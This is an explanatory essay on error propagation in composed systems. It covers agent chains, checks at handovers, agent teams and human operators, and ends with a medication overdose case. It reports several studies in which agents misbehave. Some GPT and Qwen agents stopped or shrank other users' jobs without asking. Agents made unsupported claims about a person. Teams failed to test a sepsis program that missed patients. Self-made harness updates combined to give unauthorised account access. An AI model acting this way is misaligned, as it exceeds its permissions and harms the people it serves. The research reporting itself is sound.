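When a pipeline's result is wrong, it helps to know whether better components could have prevented the error. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates errors that better components could have prevented from those they could not. It studies composed supervision, in which a model solves small problems, a rule combines its answers into an answer to a larger problem, and the model trains on that combined answer.

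For long additions, the rule splits the numbers into blocks and writes the sums of the blocks side by side. To add 1133 and 2244, the model calculates 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, and the rule gives 3377, which is correct. For 1160 and 2245, the sums are 33 and 105, and the rule gives 33105 instead of 3405. Both sums are right and the rule was applied as written, but no step carries the 1 from 105 into the block to its left.

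Let ε be the share of problems in which the model gets at least one part wrong, and ξ the share in which the joined answer would be wrong even if every part were right. The share of wrong joined answers is then at most ε + ξ and at least ξ − ε, whether or not the errors are independent. When every part is right, ε is zero and the share of wrong joined answers is exactly ξ, so further work on the parts cannot reduce it.

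Shin and colleagues showed each kind of error with very small models. When the task was to find a route through connected rooms, the joining rule was always valid, so every error came from the parts. A model that began with 79.9% accuracy on single rooms scored 19.4% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms after twelve rounds of training, while one that began at 99.4% scored 80.9%. In the addition task, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed as the model trained on wrong sums. Discarding every problem with a carry between blocks fixed this. The model could still handle such carries in tests, perhaps because it had learned carrying from sums within a block.

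Discarding bad cases did not always work so well. In a task to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string, the rule chose the longer of the runs found in the string's two halves, which is wrong when the longest run crosses the middle. Removing those cases left the model without examples of the longest runs. Its overall accuracy was high, but it was almost always wrong when the true run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either half, a failure that an average score alone would have hidden.

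*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) looked for assembly errors in language models' answers to history questions. Deciding which of two events came first, for example, requires two dates. The researchers counted a failure only if the model gave every date consistently under different wordings, answered each sub-question correctly, and still got the whole question wrong.

Three models reliably stated 88% to 90% of single facts, so a test of the facts alone would have rated them about equal. On questions that combined two facts, the first model failed in 0 of 17 cases, the second in 3 of 25 and the third in 9 of 19. These samples are small, and Yu and colleagues judged that 28% of the failures across the study were scoring or formatting errors. The models were also small by 2026 standards and had to answer with little reasoning. When the researchers let the first model reason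 at length, it corrected 23 of 32 failures on questions with four or more facts, so the size of the effect probably does not carry over to systems that reason by default.

A training experiment by Yu and colleagues is better evidence that the two kinds of error are separate. They rewarded one model for correct answers to questions that combined two or four facts. Its failure rate on four-fact questions fell from 69.8% to 24.5%, while its reliability on single facts slipped from 88.6% to 87.1%, so the improvement came entirely from combining facts better. The model improved much less on longer chains, still failing 74% of the time on eight-fact questions, compared with 81% before.

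## Chains and teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model with instructions, a role and often tools, such as web search or a way to run code. Developers connect agents so that one agent's output becomes part of another's input, usually as ordinary prose. A payment program can reject an order that has no supplier number, but an agent accepts almost any text, so a bad handover between agents rarely produces an error message.

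Prose also tends to omit what the next agent needs to judge it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each agent receives only the previous agent's text, without the source documents, a record of each statement's source or any measure of confidence. A sentence such as "costs were $63.1 billion" reads the same whether the agent copied the figure from a company's accounts or guessed it. In contract terms, the later agent assumes that the text is true, but the earlier one guarantees at most that it is usually true.

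Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give an example from maintenance. An assistant retrieves a repair procedure that a newer one has replaced, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No part seems to have failed on its own, but the repair is wrong.

### A false figure in a chain of four agents

Singh and Pawar built a chain that writes reports on companies. A researcher agent extracts figures from a company's official filings, and an analyst calculates changes and ratios from those figures alone. A writer turns the results into a report of 300 to 500 words. A reviewer, which has no access to the filings, checks that the report is internally consistent.

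In one example, the researcher agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates that costs rose 8.3% in a year. The writer adds that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and mentions disrupted supply chains. The reviewer finds the reasoning sound and approves the report. The 8.3% rise implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before, so with the true figure the analyst would have calculated a fall of 4%.

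This is probably an illustration, because its error of 12.8% is smaller than those in the experiment. Singh and Pawar ran the chain on 140 questions about company filings, using GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, for all four agents. After the researcher agent finished, a program altered two or three numbers per question, 346 in all. It changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. To find the alterations in each agent's output, Singh and Pawar had the larger model GPT-4o search for suspicious statements without seeing the correct figures, and they used a simple program to compare the numbers with the correct ones.

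| Output checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the number-matching program | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline happened before the text reached the reviewer. The analyst's step caused the largest drop, because a wrong percentage is harder to trace than a wrong amount. Both methods missed the same 82 of the 346 alterations in the final reports. Singh and Pawar count all 82 as errors that survived undetected, but some may have dropped out of the text. In a later experiment with another model, about 39% of the alterations disappeared even with no checks in place.

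These are component errors that other components passed on, because correct figures from the researcher agent would have prevented them. The other three agents mostly followed their instructions, much as the links in the MIT network correctly carried damaged packets.

### Where to place the checks

Singh and Pawar model the chain as four states that an error passes through: a raw fact, a calculation based on it, a narrative, and an approved conclusion in which the error is no longer visible. An error has probability s₁ of escaping the check at the first handover, s₂ at the second and s₃ at the third, so the share of errors that survive all three checks is s₁ × s₂ × s₃.

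To measure these probabilities, they ran the chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash and placed a number-matching program at each handover. When the program found a wrong number, it added a note telling the next agent to use the correct one. It found 75.4% of the errors at the first handover, 51.7% at the second and 10.7% at the third, so the escape rates were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. The product of these rates is 10.6%, but 16.2% of the errors survived in the experiment.

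| Checks | Errors in the final report | Reports with no inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| One, after the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| One at each handover | 16.2% | 68.6% |

Singh and Pawar advise developers to check the handover from researcher to analyst first, then the one from analyst to writer, and to skip checking the third handover if money is short. Their general rule is to check a claim just before a step that makes it harder to verify.

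The results support early checks, but less strongly than the paper suggests. The check after the last agent could report an error but not correct it, because no agent followed. The design therefore gave early checks part of their advantage. All the checks also had access to the correct figures, which few real pipelines have.

The 89.3% escape rate is also misleading. It appears to be a share of all 346 errors, but the earlier checks had removed most of them, and only about a quarter were still in the writer's text. The third check found roughly two-fifths of those. In the first experiment, which had no earlier checks, number matching still found 65% of the alterations in the writer's text, so turning figures into prose hides far fewer than 89.3% of them.

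Multiplying the rates also assumes that the checks miss errors independently. Three independent checks with these rates would have found 89.4% of the errors, but the real ones found 76.9%, barely more than the first alone. All three used the same program and tended to miss the same errors, for instance when an agent had written a number in a different format.

Checking at every handover also lowered the reports' score for internal consistency, to 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 with only the final check. In about a third of the cases that the program caught, the next agent removed the wrong number without inserting the right one. Singh and Pawar did not test the obvious alternative of passing each figure in a labelled field with its source.

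### Chains that correct themselves

Errors do not always get worse along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 two-agent chains and 250 three-agent chains on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. The researchers inserted no errors in these runs. They split each of the 1,250 answers into single claims, compared these with reference facts, and gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less support for its claims.

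In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next.

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It moved closer to the facts | 19.4% |
| It stayed wrong | 21.3% |
| It disappeared | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
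| It was right, and the next agent distorted or removed it | 3.8% |
| Its meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

The hallucination score improved along the chain, but factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Some of the improvement therefore came from deleting detail, including correct detail.

Judging by the averages, GPT-5.3 always came first in the main experiment and Llama 3 always third, so the improvement could be due to Llama 3 being the better model. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders. Chains ending with Llama 3 scored 0.263 and 0.271, and chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, where lower is better. Even the chains ending with GPT-5.3 did better than the 0.418 it averaged when it answered first, so seeing earlier answers does seem to help.

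The agents in this study received the original question and all the earlier answers. The questions were about general knowledge that the models had probably learned in training, so a later agent could check a claim against that knowledge as well as the text it was given. Singh and Pawar's reviewer had no independent source for Boeing's costs.

### Predicting how far an error spreads

Escape rates measured on one chain are of little use for predicting those on a differently arranged one. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to use measurements of each agent to predict how a whole system will respond to an error. Their model, REPA, uses pairs of runs on the same question, one with the original input and one with an inserted error. A language-model judge scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs in factual errors, invented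 content, faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task.

For each agent, REPA estimates two tables of numbers, A and M:

change in input = A × (inserted error and changes in earlier agents' outputs)

change in output = M × (change in input)

Applying these equations to the agents in the order they run gives a prediction for the final answer. The method resembles the error recursion for numerical models, but it sums the contributions when several paths lead to the same agent and has no term for errors that an agent introduces itself.

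Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy, on questions that required facts from several documents. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of conditions averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. A simpler method that linked the inserted error directly to the final change reached 0.47. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26.

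On the researchers' own benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten subject areas, the ranking correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. REPA can therefore help a developer choose between designs, but it does not predict how often the final answer will be wrong. The judge for the main predictions received a description of the inserted error and an instruction to ignore it, but the description may still have influenced the scores.

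In the same experiments, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average across the six arrangements when one agent received a false statement, but by 16 to 27 points when the false statement was in the input that all the agents shared. The other agents can often compensate when one is misled, but a vote or a debate offers little protection when all of them have read the same false statement.

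REPA can also help choose which agent should receive more information. Giving retrieved documents to only the agent REPA selected raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over using no documents, while increasing the text processed by 16%. Giving them to every agent meant processing far more text and was clearly better for only one of the three models.

### When responsibility falls between agents

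Teams of agents can also fail when no agent has stated anything false. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues sorted observed failures into flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the result. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. It can cause failures that involve all three.

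In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% goal, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

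The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a team of nine running on the same model. The team's manager divided the work into eight modules, and eight programmers, who could not message each other, each wrote one. The second task was to write a program that recommends news articles. Its limit on misinformation and its target for views were also incompatible. The table shows how many points lower the teams scored on safety than the single agents. Safety was the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the second.

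| Claude model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it. These three behaviours account statistically for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the news gap, a share that is not statistically significant. The analysis can't prove that the behaviours caused the gaps, because the researchers only observed them. A Claude model also labelled the transcripts after seeing how each run had turned out, although it had to support every label with a quotation. Diffusion of responsibility is a convincing explanation for the sepsis results, but most of the news gap must have another cause.

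The sepsis teams' failure is close to a pure interaction failure. A programmer agent that delivers a working module has met its specification, and agents that stay within their assigned task are often safer than agents that don't. But no agent in the basic team was responsible for checking whether the assembled program missed dying patients. One could object that a team that missed more cases also spent less, so it chose differently between incompatible goals. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard because it reflects the priorities of a model working on the whole task.

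Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. The researchers tried a group chat and three kinds of review, in which a dedicated reviewer, another programmer or the manager had to approve each module. Instructing the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not make the reviews more reliable. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for overall safety did not work reliably either.

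The most reliable remedy had two parts. Before dividing the work, the manager wrote a document stating the safety requirements of the whole system. The manager also made one programmer the safety lead, who was responsible for testing the assembled program and could change any file. With both measures, the sepsis teams caught about as many cases as the single agents did, whichever model they used. The news teams came within a few points of the single agents, except those using Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

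The safety lead made the team test and repair the program more often. The document seems to have made the individual modules more cautious, but it didn't increase testing or repair. In a third test, on consulting proposals, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command brought teams of Opus 4.1 agents above the level of a single agent. Most of the other models had smaller gaps between teams and single agents to begin with.

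### Agents that share a resource

Srinivasan's teams had a common task, but agents working for different people increasingly interact. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent, across 77 scenarios and up to five models. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers competed to have their changes tested and merged before a software release. A third was a fully booked clinic, where an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving somebody else's appointment. The table gives results for teams whose agents could exchange messages.

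| Setting and measure | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

As teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT and Qwen agents that did act often stopped or shrank others' jobs without asking.

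In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group order or booking, and one user had a request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. The teams' failures resemble the race between AWS's enactors. In 94% to 99% of completed team runs, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. When it did, the final order honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% otherwise.

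The remedy also resembles the one for such races. Paliskara and colleagues made the ordering system reject an order until the agent had read its waiting messages, then repeated the runs that had failed. With this change, the agents honoured the request in 73% of the repeated runs with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% when the runs were repeated unchanged. Letting only one lead agent place the order was no better than repeating the runs unchanged.

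These are not all pure interaction failures. A Claude model acting as judge flagged an agent's unsupported claim about a person in more than half of the Claude teams' runs in this setting. The researchers did not establish whether such claims caused the poor results.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates a simpler cause of failure, which is that the agents all reason alike. Nine agents each send a job to one of two services or wait. One service can complete six jobs and the other can complete two, so the group can complete at most eight. If all nine agents reason in the same way from the same information and choose the larger service, the group completes only six. If each agent instead chose at random with the best possible odds, the group would complete an average of 7.4 jobs.

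Groups of agents lost capacity in this way with all five models tested. Giving each agent a different number to base its choice on reduced the loss. With two of the models, groups that shared one number chose each service about as often overall as groups with different numbers, but completed far fewer jobs. Every agent in such a group can choose sensibly, but the group wastes capacity because the agents' choices are correlated.

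### Settings that are safe one at a time

The parts of a single agent can also interact badly. Many agents now revise their own memory, instructions, reusable procedures and tools as they gain experience. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a rule that gives authorised people access to stored accounts. One update adds Bob to the list of authorised people, and another stores the details of a bank account in memory. Either update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account, as Spera's theorem about combined abilities would predict.

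To test whether this happens in practice, the researchers let an agent running on Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open model, produce updates using established self-improvement methods, with no attacker involved. For each pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither, with each one alone and with both. They kept a pair only if the agent was safe with neither update and with each one alone, and if neither update made it less useful. They tested sets of three the same way, keeping a set only if each individual update and each pair in it had passed.

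| Benchmark | Pairs kept | Unsafe together | Sets of three kept | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | not tested | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

These 61 cases are clear examples of interaction failure, because the researchers had confirmed that each part was acceptable by itself. The rates differ about tenfold between benchmarks with different tasks, so they do not show how common the problem is in general. The sets of three also show that testing every pair is not enough. As with telephone services, the number of combinations grows quickly: ten versions each of an agent's memory, instructions and tools make 300 pairs and 1,000 sets of three.

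### When several agents do better than one

Teams can achieve things that a single agent does not. Paliskara and colleagues point out that OpenAI used a large number of agents working together for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They also cite Shen and colleagues, who found that simulated firms staffed by agents were more effective than individual agents but less aligned, meaning less faithful to the values their developers had trained into them. Pan and colleagues report a similar trade-off in some hierarchies of agents, where longer chains of delegation completed more tasks but broke more rules about what the agents were authorised to do.

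Other results are less favourable to teams. Paliskara and colleagues cite one study in which a single agent often matched a team of identical ones, and another, covering 260 configurations, in which coordination lowered accuracy on tasks whose steps had to be done in order. Pan and colleagues report a proof by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi that a chain of delegation can do no better than one ideal decision-maker with the same information, unless the agents obtain new information along the way. Real agents are not ideal, so splitting up a task may still help when it is too large for one agent to handle well.

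How a team of agents is organised can matter more than whether a team is used at all. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues instructed the team's agents not to offer urgent patients any alternative to a visit that day, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. The Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent. The Sonnet 5 teams' rate rose from 65% to 92%, compared with 74% for the single agent. The single agents apparently worked without these instructions, so the result does not show that a team would beat an equally well-instructed single agent. With the computing budget, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value also helped teams of four and eight outperform the single agent, but not teams of sixteen.

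More communication did not always help. In the clinic, for four of the five models, teams that could not send messages did as well as or better than teams that could. They still had shared patient notes, which contained most of the information they needed.

Reviewers helped in Jamshidi's chains but not reliably in Srinivasan's teams, and Singh and Pawar's reviewer found almost nothing to correct. The results suggest that a reviewer needs information missing from the author's text, such as the original question, the source documents or the finished program's output. It also needs the authority to change the result, which Srinivasan's safety lead had but the reviewers of single modules largely lacked.

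Stronger models help with some of these problems. Singh and Pawar asked several models, which could not see the filings, to find altered numbers in the researcher's output. Llama 3 70B found 51% and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B found 87%. Wrong amounts of money were harder to find than wrong percentages because many of them were plausible. However well it reasons, a model cannot tell that a plausible figure is false if it has nothing to compare it with. The largest model in the REPA experiments was the most accurate on clean inputs, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when all their agents received the same error.

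There is no sign yet that coordination problems shrink steadily as models improve. In the computing-budget setting, Opus 5 teams achieved 47% of what a single Opus 5 agent did, while Sonnet 5 teams achieved 38% of what a single Sonnet 5 agent did. The stronger model lost a smaller proportion but more in absolute terms. Mythos Preview, the most capable model that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, had by far the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task, so a developer who tested its teams only on news would have missed the problem on sepsis. All the models came from one company, and other families may behave differently.

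## What human operators did as an unplanned overall check

People who work between automated steps often have knowledge from outside the pipeline and the authority to act on it. Reviewers in many agent teams lack both. McCoy (2026), in *Blaming AI for Outages Overlooks the People Who Restore Service*, gives an invented example. An employee sends managers a financial report on the last business day of each month. Because one division's figures are sometimes late, she first asks a colleague about them. The written instructions include the deadline but not this check. If the company automated the job from those instructions, the report would still arrive on time, and managers would have no reason to suspect that a division's figures were missing.

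Her question to the colleague is an implicit check, like the MIT programmers' comparison of damaged files with old listings. The Patient Safety Authority (2024), a Pennsylvania state agency, describes a real case in which hospital staff often changed the directions for a drug without ordering a refill, by pressing a button marked "No Print" in the records system. This was harmless while pharmacies had no connection to the system, but as more of them joined, the button began sending them cancellations of the patients' prescriptions. A nurse discovered this while changing the directions for a patient's insulin. If the button and the pharmacies' software both worked as designed, this was an interaction failure.

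*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine kinds of role that people can play in automated decisions. Three relate to catching errors: correcting mistakes, keeping the system going when something unexpected happens, and adding friction. Some others, such as being accountable for the result, have little to do with catching errors. For pipelines, it helps to divide the three error-catching roles further.

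| Function | What the person does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Judging plausibility | Notices that a result looks wrong, often without knowing the right one | Experience of normal results |
| Supplying context | Adds a fact missing from the data, such as a division's habit of reporting late | Contact with other people |
| Slowing | Takes long enough for a mistake to come to light before the next step | Time to spare |
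| Stopping | Holds a result back or switches a process off | Authority, and the confidence to use it |
| Repairing | Corrects the result or restarts the process | Skill and access |
| Telling others | Warns whoever can remove the cause | Somebody who will act on the warning |

One person may do several of these within a minute, but automation can preserve one and lose another. A program could easily hold the monthly report until every division had submitted something, which would replace the employee's power to stop it, but it would not detect that a division had resent last month's figures because its accountant was ill. Slowing also has a drawback. During the British air traffic control failure of 2023, staff who entered flight plans by hand could not keep up with normal traffic.

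Fixing errors without telling others can do harm in the long run. McCoy points out that an experienced employee may correct the same omission for years, so everyone else believes that the instructions work as written. This is masking, in which someone downstream hides an error by correcting it. Others are less likely to learn of the fault when the employee is good at correcting it.

### Why designs leave these checks out

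Designers usually start from the written procedure, but people at work often depart from it. Safety researchers call the procedure "work as imagined" and what people do "work as done". The NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the gap with the published arrival routes at 32 US airports, which set the path, heights and speeds for crews to follow as they descend. In an earlier analysis of more than 10 million flights, only 12.4% kept to both the path and the heights, even with a tolerance of one mile to either side and 300 feet up or down.

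Flight tracks don't show why the other 87.6% deviated from the route. Some crews were probably avoiding storms, and others may have had no good reason. But an engineer who automated arrivals using only the published routes would be designing for about one flight in eight.

Another reason is that a successful check leaves no incident to investigate. NASA's reporting system for aviation safety receives nearly 2,000 reports a week, mostly about things that went wrong. Holbrook and colleagues interviewed pilots and control-tower staff, who saw adapting to routine disturbances as part of the job and so not worth reporting. The researchers compare the resulting gap with a problem from the Second World War. Analysts wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes, until the statistician Abraham Wald reasoned that aircraft hit in other places had not come back. Safety records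 can mislead in the same way, although they leave out the successes rather than the failures.

For example, people often justify removing pilots by citing the estimate that human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that equipment and weather create 1,000 dangerous situations, crews resolve 998 of them, and the crews' own mistakes cause eight more accidents. Human error then accounts for eight of ten accidents, or 80%. Removing the crews would prevent those eight but allow up to 998 others, though an automated system might resolve many of the 998 itself. The 80% figure would be the same whether crews prevented 998 accidents or none, because it counts only the accidents that happened.

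Statistics on outages have a similar weakness. McCoy cites a 2025 analysis by the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres. Nearly 40% of the organisations surveyed had suffered a major outage through human error within three years, and in 85% of those incidents, staff had failed to follow a procedure or the procedure was flawed. The 85% combines cases where staff should have followed a good procedure with cases where the company needed somebody willing to depart from a flawed one.

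### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what happens to operators when a machine takes over most of their work. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about chemical plants and other continuous industrial processes. She argues that designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the job as they can. But designers also make mistakes, and they leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

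Taking over manual control requires skills that fade without practice. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Inexperienced operators overshoot and then correct too far, so the output swings around its target. A former expert who has spent years watching a screen may now perform like a beginner, which makes it hard to tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from the operator's control. Since operators take over mainly when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than usual.

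They also need two kinds of knowledge. The first is a general understanding of how the process behaves, which people develop by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her time were depending on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same understanding. The second is knowledge of what the process is doing now. Manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm can't prepare this way.

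Watching is no easier, because vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

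Bainbridge says that manual operators notice odd readings mainly in the variables they use to control the process, and that they may be as poor as anyone else at noticing changes in the rest. Implicit checks likewise seem to work because people need the information for their own jobs. The nurse found the fault in the "No Print" button because she was using it. If a program had changed the insulin directions and a nurse had only watched a screen of completed changes, she might well have missed the cancellation.

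Bainbridge also argues that monitoring can be impossible, because a company installs a computer to make certain decisions better than people do and then asks a person to judge whether they are acceptable. This overstates the difficulty, since judging a result can be much easier than producing it. Someone who could not calculate the right dose of a drug may still know that a cupful of pills is too many. The argument is stronger for small errors, which look like ordinary results.

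Automation can also make failures harder to see. For example, a heating system can keep a room at 20°C while a window slowly works loose. The heater runs harder to compensate, so anyone watching the thermometer would see nothing wrong until the heater reached its limit, when it would be too late to fix the window cheaply. For this reason, Bainbridge wants automatic systems to fail obviously and to report when they are compensating for something unusual.

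Her remedies include letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on simulators. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators need general strategies as well as rehearsed responses. Following a manual is not enough, because no manual covers every case and operators are there to handle the cases it misses. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

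Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by a few small studies, some of which point the other way. In one, computer assistance made performance worse because people still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, an autopilot worsened performance on a simple control task but improved it in a complex simulated cockpit, so automation may help most when people are busiest. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes Bainbridge's idea further and calls variation in human performance "an indispensable asset", without which few procedures or automated systems would work. This claim is easier to accept for the nurse than for people in general, because the freedom to depart from a procedure also produces mistakes.

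### How often people step in

Airline crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on about one flight in five, usually without difficulty. Holbrook and colleagues take this figure from a working group on flight-deck automation. According to Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*, the group's 2013 report used data from a programme in which trained observers watch crews on normal flights. Holbrook and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident on a commercial jet passenger flight at two in ten million. Crews therefore handle a malfunction on about a million flights for every flight that ends in a fatal accident.

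Holbrook told Aviation Week that pilots' interventions have "kept millions of flights safe", but the one-in-five figure alone can't establish this. Many malfunctions that require a crew to act would not have caused a crash, and nobody knows what would have happened on each flight without a crew. Dealing with malfunctions is also part of a pilot's assigned job, and a malfunction is by definition a component failure. The figure is good evidence that ordinary flights depend on people, but we can learn little from it about how often people catch interaction failures that nobody asked them to look for.

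The NASA team's own work addressed that question more directly. The team searched flight records for moments when a crew prevented a problem before any limit was broken. Judging from the readings, one aircraft would have been going too fast when it reached 1,000 feet, but the crew reset the target speed in time. On another flight, the crew avoided the same problem by descending more slowly. Neither flight would normally appear in a database of incidents. The team did not estimate how often such things happen, because it was developing methods with whatever data it could get quickly. It also found that the records show what a crew did but not why, which only the crew can explain.

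Staff at a hospital in Mexico caught far fewer errors in the treatment of children with leukaemia. In *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, Vázquez‐Cornejo, Morales‐Ríos and colleagues followed children through the first stage of chemotherapy and found errors in 16.5% of chemotherapy orders, affecting 57.5% of the children. Staff intercepted only 3.7% of the errors that began in prescriptions, and 94.8% of the wrong-dose errors passed on through the later steps. There were 12.2 cases of overdose-related harm per 100 children.

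One hospital treating one disease can't represent hospitals in general. A study like this may also miss some caught errors, because if a nurse questions a dose and the doctor changes it before anyone files the order, the records may contain only the correct version. Even so, a 3.7% interception rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reliably catch errors that earlier steps let through. The size of the errors probably matters a lot, since a dose 10% too high looks normal to most people.

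Large errors can also get through, and people cause some of them. *Looking for Meds in All the Wrong Places*, published by AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient safety network, describes a nurse who misread a doctor's correct electronic order for 800 mg of phenytoin, a seizure drug, as 8,000 mg. The correct dose needed four vials. The nurse collected 32 from three dispensing machines and gave them in two infusion bags, and the patient died within minutes. Colleagues who came to help with the resuscitation noticed the dozens of vials. The nurse had handled the vials one after another, but the colleagues saw them with fresh eyes, like the newcomer who helped limit the damage at Three Mile Island.

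### The overdose at UCSF

The medical centre of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had good reasons to let a robot fill its prescriptions. Golden Gate Xpress' *Pharmaceutical method utilizes robots to save lives* (2011) quotes the centre's director of pharmaceutical services as saying that people picking drugs by hand choose the wrong one in 0.5% to 1.5% of cases, so someone has to check their work. A robot makes less than one error per million doses. UCSF (2011) reported no errors in the first 350,000 doses. At the manual rate, staff would have made 1,750 to 5,250 errors in that many doses before anyone checked their work.

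In 2013, a 16-year-old boy came to UCSF's children's hospital for a colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disease and regularly took Septra, a common antibiotic. His dose was one pill, but the hospital gave him about 39. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, traced the error step by step in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

The error began when a pharmacist asked the physician to change her original order to a dose of 160 mg, according to *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015). The physician typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the ordering system kept the unit from her earlier entry, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Each pill contained 160 mg, so the system calculated one pill per kilogram of the boy's weight. The total was 38.5 pills, which implies that he weighed about 38.5 kg. EyeWorld (2017) gives a different version, in which the pharmacist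 entered the dose and the system used a default unit for children under 40 kg.

The physician dismissed the system's warning. Colleagues had advised her to ignore such alerts, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue*. Wachter told WHYY in *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine* that physicians receive 30,000 to 40,000 of them a month, while monitors in the hospital's intensive care units produce 2.5 million. Her signature sent the order back to the pharmacy as approved by a licensed physician. The robot sealed each pill in a barcoded packet.

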